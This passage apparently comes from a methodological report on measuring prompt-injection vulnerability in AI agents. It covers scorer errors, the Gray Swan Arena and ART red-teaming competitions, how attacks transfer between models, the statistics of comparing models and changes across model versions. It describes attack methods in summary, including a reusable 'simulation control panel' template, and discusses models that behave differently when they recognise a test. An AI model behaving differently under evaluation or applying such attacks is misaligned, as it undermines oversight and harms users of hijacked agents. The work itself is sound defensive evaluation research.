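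Scoring errors can also make equally vulnerable models appear different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed against two systems exactly half the time, and the scorer is 80% accurate on both, but the observed success rates are 46% and 60%. These rates would result if the scorer correctly identified 76% of successful attacks and 84% of failed ones on the first system, and 90% and 70% on the second. The researchers also cite a real case in which scorers often mistook a safe behaviour of the long-superseded Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They recommend reporting the scorer's accuracy separately for each model and each method of attack.

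### Checking the scorer by hand

To measure a scorer's errors, people label a sample of attempts without seeing the scorer's verdicts, then compare the two. Liu and colleagues drew 339 of their 2,826 results at random, and two researchers reviewed each one independently. They agreed on 98% and settled the rest by discussion. The automated scorer was right on 99.1% of the sample, which corresponds to three mistakes.

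Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish missed successes from failures wrongly counted as successes. If 240 of the 339 attempts were real successes and 99 were real failures, a scorer that missed three successes would have a sensitivity of 98.75% and a specificity of 100%. If it instead counted three failures as successes, its specificity would be 97%, with a 95% interval for the false-positive rate of about 1% to 9%. A 9% false-positive rate would make the scorer useless for measuring a success rate of 1%, but it would barely affect the study's conclusion that the editors are highly vulnerable, since correcting for it would only lower an observed rate of 41% to about 35%.

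*PISmith* checked its scoring model against two people's labels for 200 attempts. The people disagreed with the model on four attempts, all of which it had counted as successes. The paper concludes that the false-positive rate is at most 2%, but it divides the four mistakes by all 200 attempts instead of by the number that really failed. If half of the attempts were failures, the false-positive rate in the sample would be 4%.

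With estimates of sensitivity and specificity, a tester can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. For the first model in the table, it gives (0.0392 − 0.03) / 0.92, or 1.0%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the estimator to language models used as scorers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to narrow it by choosing which cases to check by hand.

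The correction can be unreliable when specificity is estimated from a small sample. If a tester estimates the 97% specificity from 100 real failures, the false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 8.5%. Correcting an observed rate of 3.9% then gives a true rate of about 3% if the false-positive rate is 1%, and a negative number if it is 8.5%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a 2026 study of recommendation systems, based one estimate of specificity on only three labelled cases, and the correction pushed three of four rates below zero.

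*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is also unstable when the scorer is weak. With 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity, for example, the correction divides by 0.2, which multiplies any error in the observed rate by five. Using one hand-checked sample for several models assumes that the scorer makes the same mistakes on all of them.

When successes are rare, testers can avoid much of the scoring error by reading every attempt that the scorer marks as a success. At an observed rate of 3.9%, 1,000 attempts produce only about 39 to read. Testers can then read a random sample of the remaining 961 to estimate how many successes the scorer missed.

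### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfect scorer can give a misleading result if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Fisher suspects that Qwen3.5 did this. It often complied after identifying the payload as an injection, and he thinks this was because it inferred that compliance was the grader's expected response. He says that when he pasted the same payload into a terminal by hand, the model inferred that the test called for a refusal and refused.

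This is weak evidence. It comes from one person's reading of one model's transcripts, and he counted the attempts in which the model noticed an injection, which is different from noticing a test. A model can recognise an attack and carry on without considering a grader. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) has a category for reasoning that recognises the risk but doesn't lead to a successful defence. Pasting the payload by hand also changes the situation in other ways, because a pasted transcript, as Fisher says, looks like a document to analyse. Another model in his test, MiniMax M3, noticed the injection in 81 of 87 attempts and complied in five.

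Research on test recognition gives his idea some support, but the closest studies use other kinds of prompt. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran Qwen3-32B, an older model, 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests written like jailbreaks. The model complied about 65% of the time when its reasoning mentioned no test, 57.3% when it mentioned a test of the model's abilities, and 25.2% when it mentioned a test of the model's safety. These results therefore don't suggest that recognising a test makes a model more compliant overall.

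Some requests may arouse more suspicion than others, so Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences about being tested into the model's reasoning. According to the paper's results section, sentences about testing abilities mostly reduced compliance, but according to its discussion, they reduced refusals. Because of this contradiction, the experiment can't show whether the model's guess about the test affects its behaviour.

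Other findings are mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which mentioning a test had little effect on the behaviour of open reasoning models, and another in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that models can also recognise a test without saying so. Searching their reasoning will therefore miss some cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

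Models may recognize a test less often when the suspicious text comes through a tool. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 15 models received hints about a preferred answer. Their reasoning treated the task as a test in 0.9% of cases when the hint came through a tool and 2.7% when it came from the user. But a hint is much less conspicuous than an order to output a meaningless code, so Fisher's rate could be far higher.

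*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) distinguishes between models recognizing a test because the environment is unrealistic and recognizing it because of the task itself. Testers can make the environment more realistic by replaying records of real use. For the task, Fisher suggests replacing the code string with a goal that makes sense in the scenario. A direct test of his explanation would compare the two kinds of goal while keeping the wording, the size of the demand and the setting the same. People who don't know the outcomes would then label whether the reasoning mentions a test.

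## Does a finding on one model hold for another?

An attack that works on one model often works on others, but how often depends on which model it first worked against. The most detailed evidence comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with $40,000 in prizes. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have since released successors to their models among the 13.

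### How the Arena worked

Each of the 41 scenarios begins partway through a conversation in which a user has given an agent an ordinary task. The agent calls tools such as email or shopping functions in 18 scenarios, works in a code repository in 15 and operates a graphical interface in 8. The participant fills one gap in the data the agent is about to read. The agent then has a single turn, in which it can call several tools. In one scenario, the user asks whether any emails are urgent. The attacker controls a marketing email and tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary.

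The scorer had two parts. A program checked whether the agent took the harmful action, for example by matching the name and arguments of a tool call. A language model then graded the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether the reply hid the attack from the user. The organisers took the pass mark of 7 from earlier competitions and didn't tune it on this data. Thirty-two scenarios used both parts, seven used only the program, and two used only the language model.

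Participants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attempt for scoring, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. The organisers divided the successes by all attempts, which gives an overall rate of 3.2%. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8%.

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of about 12,000 attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of about 19,600). The organisers excluded four pilot scenarios from these rates. In the other 37, attackers succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario and against Opus 4.5 in 13.

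The concealment rule widens the gap between these two models. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the concealment check on the reply. For Opus 4.5, 23.7% of harmful actions passed that check, so its overall attack success rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini was about eight times as vulnerable as Opus when all harmful actions are counted, and 17 times as vulnerable when only those that passed the check are counted.

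### What the competition rates depend on

The attackers could read the whole conversation up to the injection and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce, which is more than most real attackers would know. The organisers therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks. That is reasonable with respect to the attackers' knowledge, but the rates also include beginners' clumsy attempts, and a skilled attacker with a good payload can do much better. The strong attacks that The Decoder reported on, for example, broke Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, about nine times the success rate against it in the Arena.

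Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, and the 50 most active made about 88% of the attempts. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate, so it's unlikely that some models did badly just because more people attacked them. Differences in the attackers' skill or tactics could still have affected the results. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so someone who found an attack that worked on a weak model could collect more successes there by reusing it with small changes.

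When a model enters a competition can also matter. GPT-5.1 joined for the second of the two main waves, when participants had already learnt which attacks worked. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on Gray Swan's earlier Agent Red Teaming (ART) competition, notes that OpenAI's late entry of o3 may have inflated the model's attack success rate.

The Arena's confidence intervals don't account for any of this. The organisers report a success rate of 4.82% for tool-use scenarios, with an interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The usual formula gives an interval that narrow for roughly 90,000 independent attempts, but a few dozen people wrote most of the Arena's attempts, often as variations on one idea.

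The models didn't all run in the same setting either. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 had their reasoning mode on, while the other ten had it off. Three models can't process images, so they weren't tested on the computer-use scenarios, where Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, at 16.2%. Without those scenarios, Gemini would still rank last, but by much less. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their filters, so the rates describe models without the protection a finished product may have.

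Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, but the participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and staff from OpenAI, Meta and two government institutes also co-authored the paper.

### Running successful attacks on other models

After the competition, the organisers tested how well attacks transfer between models. For each combination of model and scenario, they sampled up to nine successful attacks, which gave 2,679 in total. They ran each attack once on all 13 models and two others, but models without image support got only the 2,449 attacks that don't involve a graphical interface.

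| Model the attacks first broke | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that broke resistant models usually worked on vulnerable ones, but the reverse was rare. None of the 276 attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. If those attacks were independent, the Wilson upper bound on their success rate would be 1.4%. The attacks taken from Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on other models, but these rates are less precise because there were only 44 attacks. The 95% interval for the lowest rate runs from about 30% to 59%.

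Even a transfer rate of 44% is high, given that many attacks failed when the organisers repeated them on the model they had first broken. For the Claude and GPT models, the repeat rate was at least 50%, which the organisers describe as similar to the rates for more vulnerable models. An attack that transfers 44% of the time may therefore be nearly as reliable on the new model as on the old one.

The organisers suggest that attacks on resistant models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that attacks differ only in strength and models only in resistance. An attack that breaks the most resistant model would then usually be a strong one that also breaks weaker models. This would produce the same one-way pattern even if every model had the same kind of weakness. To separate the two explanations, researchers could look for attacks that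 repeatedly break Opus 4.5 but repeatedly fail on a weaker model. The simpler explanation rules out such attacks, so finding many would show that models fail in different ways.

The competition may also have raised the transfer rates. Participants could perfect an attack on an easy model and then try it on Opus, in which case the attacks that broke Opus had already worked on another model. The organisers acknowledge that reusing strategies across models may inflate the results.

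They also searched the successful attacks for near-copies. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all written by one participant, and covered 21 scenarios and nine models. These attacks shared a template that presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Gray Swan's summary of the results, calls this a structural weakness in how language models process instructions. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says only that such attacks potentially exploit weaknesses that the models share. That caution is justified, because the 63 successes show that the template can work on nine models, but nobody can calculate how often it works without a count of the failures.

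### How selecting successful attacks changes the results

The same models look far more vulnerable in the transfer test than in the competition. Attack success rates rose from 0.5% to 2.5% for Opus 4.5, from 4.8% to 30% for Kimi K2 with reasoning, and from 8.5% to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates are higher because the transfer test used only attacks that had already worked on at least one model, whereas the competition rates include every failed attempt.

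A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that out of 1,000 payloads, 100 are strong and succeed half the time, while the other 900 are weak and succeed 1% of the time. One run of each produces about 59 successes (50 from strong payloads and 9 from weak ones), a rate of 5.9%. A tester keeps those 59 payloads and runs them on a second model that is exactly as vulnerable as the first. About 25 succeed, or 43%. Rerunning them on the first model would also give 43%, since some of the original successes were lucky.

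The selection of attacks can also change how models rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model in the competition, but Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) did worse in the transfer test. One likely reason is that the transfer set was limited to nine attacks per scenario. Gemini's rate in the competition corresponds to almost 1,700 successes, many of which could have come from reusing a few effective attacks. The transfer set includes 344 of those successes. Another likely reason is that only 230 of the 2,679 attacks in the transfer set (9%) involve a graphical interface, where Gemini had been weakest.

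The choice of source model matters even more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed about 1% of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL and at least 44% of those taken from Opus 4.5. A tester could therefore judge Sonnet almost immune or badly vulnerable, depending on which of the two groups they used. The full set leans towards attacks like those from Qwen3 VL because vulnerable models supplied most of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, supplied 344 attacks, while Opus 4.5 supplied 44.

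Each model's rate also includes attacks that had already worked on that model. The 2.5% rate for Opus 4.5 amounts to about 67 successes, and at least 22 of those came from the 44 attacks taken from Opus itself. Without them, its rate would be 1.7% or lower. A fairer transfer test would score each model only on attacks taken from other models, with the same number from each.

ART produced a similar jump. Its organisers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter scorer and kept up to five for each combination of model and scenario, about 4,700 in all. After one of these attacks, models had violated a policy in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. After ten attacks, most models had done so in nearly all scenarios.

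### Capability, size and family

The Arena's organisers tested whether more capable models are harder to hijack by comparing the success rate of attacks on each model with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was r = −0.31, where −1 would mean that the success rate falls in a straight line as the score rises and 0 would mean no linear relation. The p-value was 0.3, so if there were no underlying relation, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30% of the time.

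Thirteen models are too few to show that capability is irrelevant. The standard method for calculating a correlation's interval transforms r to ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). With n = 13, the 95% interval for r runs from −0.74 to 0.29. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a strong tendency for more capable models to be safer to a weak tendency for them to be less safe. If the true correlation were −0.5, a study of 13 models would detect it only about 40% of the time. A study would need about 29 models for an 80% chance of detecting it, or about 85 if the true correlation were −0.3. These calculations treat the models as independent, but three of the 13 are Claude models and presumably share much of their training.

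ART collected more data, with almost 2,000 participants making 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, but it didn't settle the question. The organisers again found that more capable models tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, and again considered the relation too inconsistent to rely on. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different success rates, and GPT-4.5 was far larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not proportionally more resistant. ART also covers attacks other than prompt injection. In many scenarios the user is the attacker, and some goals, such as getting the agent to write malicious code, are typical of jailbreaks.

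Within the Claude 4.5 generation, attack success rates in the Arena fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. However, three models would fall into that order by chance one time in six, and only Haiku had its reasoning mode on. Part of the difference also comes from the concealment rule. Dividing each rate by the share of harmful actions that passed the check on the reply suggests that Haiku took the harmful action in about 3.1% of attempts, Sonnet in 2.7% and Opus in 2.1%. The order stays the same, but Haiku's rate drops from more than two and a half times Opus's to one and a half times.

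Dziemian argues that model family predicts resistance far better than capability does. Some results support this. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond but had quite different attack success rates, while the Claude models all had low ones. In ART, attacks also transferred especially well between models from the same company, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But only three families had more than one model in the Arena (Claude had three, GPT-5 and Nova two each), so the other six models provide no evidence about how alike models in a family are. The organisers also did not test how well one member's rate predicts another's.

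### Comparing two models fairly

The best way to compare two models is to run the same payloads on both, in the same scenarios and setting, with the same scorer and the same number of tries. The tester should fix the payloads in advance and leave out any chosen because they had broken one of the models. With an adaptive attack the payloads will differ, but the tester can still match the user tasks and goals and give the same attacker an equal number of tries on each model.

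As with the two copies of Qwen3-4B that He and colleagues trained, only the cases with different outcomes help to tell the models apart, and McNemar's test uses only those. Let b be the number in which only the first model followed the injection, and c the number in which only the second did. If the models are equally vulnerable, each of these cases is as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like a coin toss. The test calculates

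z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. When b + c is small, the tester should work out the exact coin-toss probability.

Chen and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare attack methods. They ran several attacks on the same 949 AgentDojo cases with three models, so their results can also illustrate a comparison between models. One hand-written template succeeded in about 224 cases (23.60%) on Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 192 (20.22%) on GPT-4.1-nano, a difference of 32. Both models have since been superseded. The totals don't show how many cases succeeded on both models, so the table works through two possibilities.

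| Cases that broke both models | Only Gemini 2.5 Flash | Only GPT-4.1-nano | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (as many as unrelated failures would give) | 179 | 147 | 0.08 |
| 150 | 74 | 42 | 0.003 |

The difference between two models is clearer when more of their failures overlap, because fewer cases add noise. Totals don't show this overlap, so testers should also publish the result of each case.

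A significant result would still apply only to that template. Another of the hand-written templates reversed the order, with rates of 15.49% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20.48% on GPT-4.1-nano. A comparison of models therefore needs many templates, as a test of one model does. The tester also has to allow for cases that share a template or goal, since McNemar's test treats every case as independent. The ranking can also depend on the type of attack. Conley and Chang got different rankings from single messages and conversations.

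### How many attempts a comparison needs

Two models with similar success rates are hard to tell apart. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂ and the attempts are independent, the number needed per model is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², calculated before rounding the two terms. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference between two equal models to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size (80% power). For rates of 10% and 20%, the result is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 200.

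| True success rates | Independent attempts per model (illustration) |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 1.0% and 0.5% | 4,700 |

One model is twice as vulnerable as the other in every row, but the number of attempts needed to tell them apart rises steeply as successes become rare. Even 4,700 attempts on each model would produce only about 47 successes on one and 24 on the other. As models improve, a few hundred attempts are no longer enough to rank the best ones.

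Testing both models on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. To tell a 10% failure rate from a 20% one with McNemar's test, a tester needs about 200 cases if the two models fail independently, but only about 76 if the weaker model fails every case that the stronger one fails.

A leaderboard also makes it easy to compare many models at once. If 22 models were all equally vulnerable, about 12 of their 231 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level by chance.

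### Comparisons of newer models

The available comparisons of models released since mid-2026 come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Schneier on Security quotes one that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July. It used a Gray Swan benchmark and gave the attacker up to 15 attempts. Attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5, the most vulnerable of the four Claude models listed. The least vulnerable model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5%. A newer release has since superseded Opus 5.

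Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, and by default they include the company's safeguards. A fair comparison would give the rival models their makers' safeguards too. Training could also have favoured Claude. After the Arena, Gray Swan gave each company the attacks that had broken its own models, to help it train defences, and held others back to keep the benchmark useful. The attacks Anthropic received included those that transferred best. If the benchmark in Anthropic's comparison contains similar attacks, Claude may have an advantage on it that wouldn't extend to unfamiliar attacks.

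OpenAI's own figures reverse part of Anthropic's ranking. The table compares the three GPT-5.6 models, with OpenAI's rates for indirect injection as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

| Model | Anthropic's test, within 15 attempts | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

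Sol, the most capable of the three, is the most resistant in Anthropic's test and the least resistant in OpenAI's. The gaps in OpenAI's test are small, and reliably detecting the one between Sol and Luna would take about 7,400 independent attempts per model. The reversal may therefore be partly chance, but the tests probably also use different attacks. VentureBeat found that the big vendors use different tests or, in Google's case, publish no injection results. It says that OpenAI reported only an internal test with known attacks for the earlier GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports another Anthropic result, a 0% attack success rate across 129 browser scenarios. That result can be compared with another vendor's figure for a rival model only if the rival was tested on the same scenarios.

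PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a leaderboard from a company that sells AI security services, tested 22 models on simulated office work at the same level of reasoning effort. Injections succeeded least often against Gemini 4 Carbon (2.4%), followed by Gemini 4 Argon (4.3%), GPT-6 Astra (7.6%), and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5 (10.0% each). They succeeded most often against Grok 4.5 (91.4%). The percentages are all consistent with 210 attempts per model, probably 42 cases run five times each. That is too few to distinguish neighbouring models near the top, since telling 7.6% from 10.0% would take about 2,200 independent attempts per model. The models in 8th to 17th place range from 30.0% to 39.0%, and even the difference between the first and last of these ten is only borderline significant.

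Larger gaps are more informative. Opus 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on PromptArmor's leaderboard, with 10.0% against 33.3%, and that gap would be significant even if the five runs of each case counted as one. Anthropic used different attacks and also found Opus 5 more resistant, but the size of the difference varied. Sol's rate was ten times that of Opus 5 in Anthropic's test and about three times in PromptArmor's.

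## Does a finding survive a new version or a different setting of the same model?

A result for one version of a model is weak evidence about the next, because attack success rates have fallen with some new releases and risen with others. Even within one version, changing the safeguards or a few words of the system prompt can raise the rate from near zero to a third or more. Testers therefore need to record exactly what they tested and rerun their payloads after any change.

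### What a model's name refers to

Many developers let customers request a dated version of a model by its own identifier. They also offer models under product names, which they can switch to a different version at any time. OpenAI's "gpt-4o", for instance, has referred to several dated releases. If a tester records only the product name, readers cannot tell which version produced the result.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, all long superseded, answered the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose.

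Names can also mislead about which model was tested. The blogger thezvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that these two Claude releases are one underlying model with different safeguards. He adds that METR, which evaluates AI models, received an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so an outside test may not describe the public model exactly. One name can also cover two models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the report released with the model, describes safety classifiers that make the system fall back to the older Opus 4.8.

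Testers can watch for unannounced changes by repeating a fixed measurement. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a cheap method. The researchers send the same prompt many times, ask for a single token, and record the probabilities the model gives to possible tokens. They then check whether the average probabilities have shifted. Averaging reduces the rounding noise that makes single readings differ, and the method can detect a change as small as one step of further training.

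This shows that a model has changed, but not whether it has become easier to inject. To find that out, testers have to rerun payloads, and payloads that succeed about half the time are the most useful. Suppose a change in the model shifts the log-odds of success, ln[p/(1 − p)], by a small amount δ. The success rate then moves by about δp(1 − p), while its standard error over n attempts is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing the movement by the standard error gives

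δ√(np(1 − p)),

which is the size of the shift in standard errors. A payload that works 1% of the time needs about 25 times as many attempts to reveal the same shift as one that works 50% of the time. Testers should also repeat the measurement on an unchanged version first, because two runs of one configuration can differ by several points, as Rahman and Kim found.

To make a test repeatable, a tester should record:

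- the dated identifier, whether the model is a pre-release snapshot, and, for an open model, the exact weights and their numerical precision;
- the route to the model, such as a programming interface (API) or a finished product, and the dates of the first and last attempts;
- the full system prompt, the tools and the version of the agent software;
- the temperature, the reasoning mode and its effort level;
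- the safeguards in use, as far as the provider discloses them;
- the exact payloads, the version of the suite and the models on which the attackers developed the payloads;
- the scorer and the raw output of every attempt.

### Version changes on the same attacks

The table compares pairs of versions on the same set of attacks. Newer releases have since superseded all of these models.

| Older and newer version | Test | Older | Newer |
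|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | Arena attacks, one attempt | 45% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 | 20.8% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 | ART benchmark, within 100 | 6.0% | 9.6% |

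*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports the Gemini figures, which come from rerunning 2,679 attacks that had worked in the Arena competition. The comparison favours the newer model, Gemini 3 Pro. It wasn't in the competition, so no attacks were chosen because they had broken it, while 344 were chosen because they had broken Gemini 2.5 Pro.

This can't explain the whole gap. The older model's 45% rate is about 1,206 successes. If all 344 of those attacks worked on it again, the other 2,335 produced 862 successes, or 37%. Gemini 3 Pro had about 429 successes, and if none came from the 344, its rate on the other attacks was 18%. Even under these assumptions, the least favourable to the newer model, its rate was only about half the older model's.

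The Gray Swan benchmark, which is newer than the Arena, has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Its makers selected the attacks because they transferred well between models. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards but tested rival models through their public services, which may include safeguards. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't comparable, because participants targeted that model when they developed the attacks.

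The drop for Claude Opus at one attempt, from 0.5% to 0.2%, could be due to chance. If each attack ran once, those rates would mean about six successes and two, which is too few to tell the versions apart. The success rate within 15 attempts also fell, and the numbers there are larger. The results for OpenAI's model hardly changed between versions on this test.

Claude Opus 4.8 is the best-documented case of a version that got worse. Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 give results on three further tests. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. The browser test consists of ten attempts in each of 129 web environments, using attacks by professional red teamers. The two cards give identical results for Opus 4.8 without safeguards, so the tests appear to be the same. The table shows the share of attempts that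 succeeded, with reasoning on and safeguards off.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.34% | 0.46% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.71% | 12.0% | 50.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.0% | 0.43% | 5.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

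From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, the success rate tripled in coding and rose about fifteenfold in computer use. In coding, Shade broke 24 of the 40 scenarios at least once on Opus 4.7 and 23 on Opus 4.8, so an attacker was much more likely to succeed in one attempt on the new version, but no more likely to succeed within 200. The computer use result comes from only 14 scenarios, of which Shade broke one on Opus 4.7 and seven on Opus 4.8. An exact McNemar test gives p = 0.03 if the scenario broken on Opus 4.7 was among those seven, and p = 0.07 if it wasn't.

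The rise from 6.0% to 9.6% on the ART benchmark is weaker evidence. The benchmark covers only 19 scenarios, so the rise amounts to less than one scenario, and Anthropic calls such low rates noisy.

The browser test puts Opus 4.7 at a disadvantage because the red teamers had developed the attacks on that model. VentureBeat reported from its results that the attack success rate drops with each generation, but every other test in the same system card found Opus 4.8 less robust than Opus 4.7. One of those tests was a week-long competition in which people attacked several models at once without knowing their names. Each participant could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, so nobody could inflate the count by reusing a good payload.

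Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.8 is somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7, but thinks it strikes a better balance because it less often mistakes harmless content for an injection. A tester who measured only attack success would see the lower robustness but not this improvement.

The Mythos line worsened more, with Mythos Preview failing at least once in 18 of the 129 browser environments and Mythos 5 in 71. That gap is too large to be due to chance, however the two sets of failures overlap. But Anthropic published the results in different cards, so readers have to compare the cards to see the change, and something else about the test could have changed between them.

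Published summaries of the newest releases are mostly favourable. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its card. But it refused malicious requests least often of the models tested, so resistance to injection doesn't guarantee resistance to misuse by the user. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic calls its most resistant Haiku yet, largely matched the company's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mainly in graphical computer use.

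### Better resistance or familiar attacks

When a new version does better on an old test suite, it may have become more resistant to injection in general, or its developer may have trained it on those attacks or similar ones. The score alone is not enough to tell which happened.

Developers often have the data for such training. The Arena's organisers shared their attack data with partner companies, so those attacks are a poor test of the same companies' later models. The concern is smaller for Gemini 3 Pro, because the organisers' paper lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta as partners and doesn't mention Google. Google could still have trained on similar attacks from elsewhere.

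A tester can separate the two explanations with fresh payloads that neither the developer nor the public has seen. Both versions need to face both sets, as in this made-up example:

| Version | Old suite | Fresh payloads, if resistance is general | Fresh payloads, if training was specific to the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Newer | 5% | 6% | 35% |

The older version's results show whether the fresh payloads are as strong as the old ones. Without those results, a low success rate on the newer version could simply mean that the fresh payloads are weak. Testers therefore need to run the comparison before the provider retires the older version. A small fresh set is enough if the gap between old and fresh payloads is large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 5% and 35% on the newer version, a tester needs about 25 old and 25 fresh payloads,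 and each set must contain independent payloads rather than rewordings of one idea.

The fresh payloads also shouldn't come from attacks developed on just one of the two versions. The browser attacks developed on Opus 4.7 are fresh in that Anthropic kept the environments out of training, but they still bias the comparison. It is fairer to write the payloads without access to either version, or to give the same attackers equal time on each.

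Anthropic's tests show that a model can resist older attacks and still fail against new ones. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. By the release of Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic, the standard version of the attack tool Shade couldn't break the company's latest models in coding. Anthropic and Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker on older models, and it succeeded in 23 of 40 scenarios against Opus 4.8. In the browser, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 also rose, from near zero on the previous automated test to 31.5% on the new one.

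These results show that readers could infer little about how Opus 4.8 would handle new attacks from a rate near zero on an old suite. They don't prove that Anthropic had trained its models on the old attacks, because the new browser environments were also more complex and the professional attackers may have been better than the old program.

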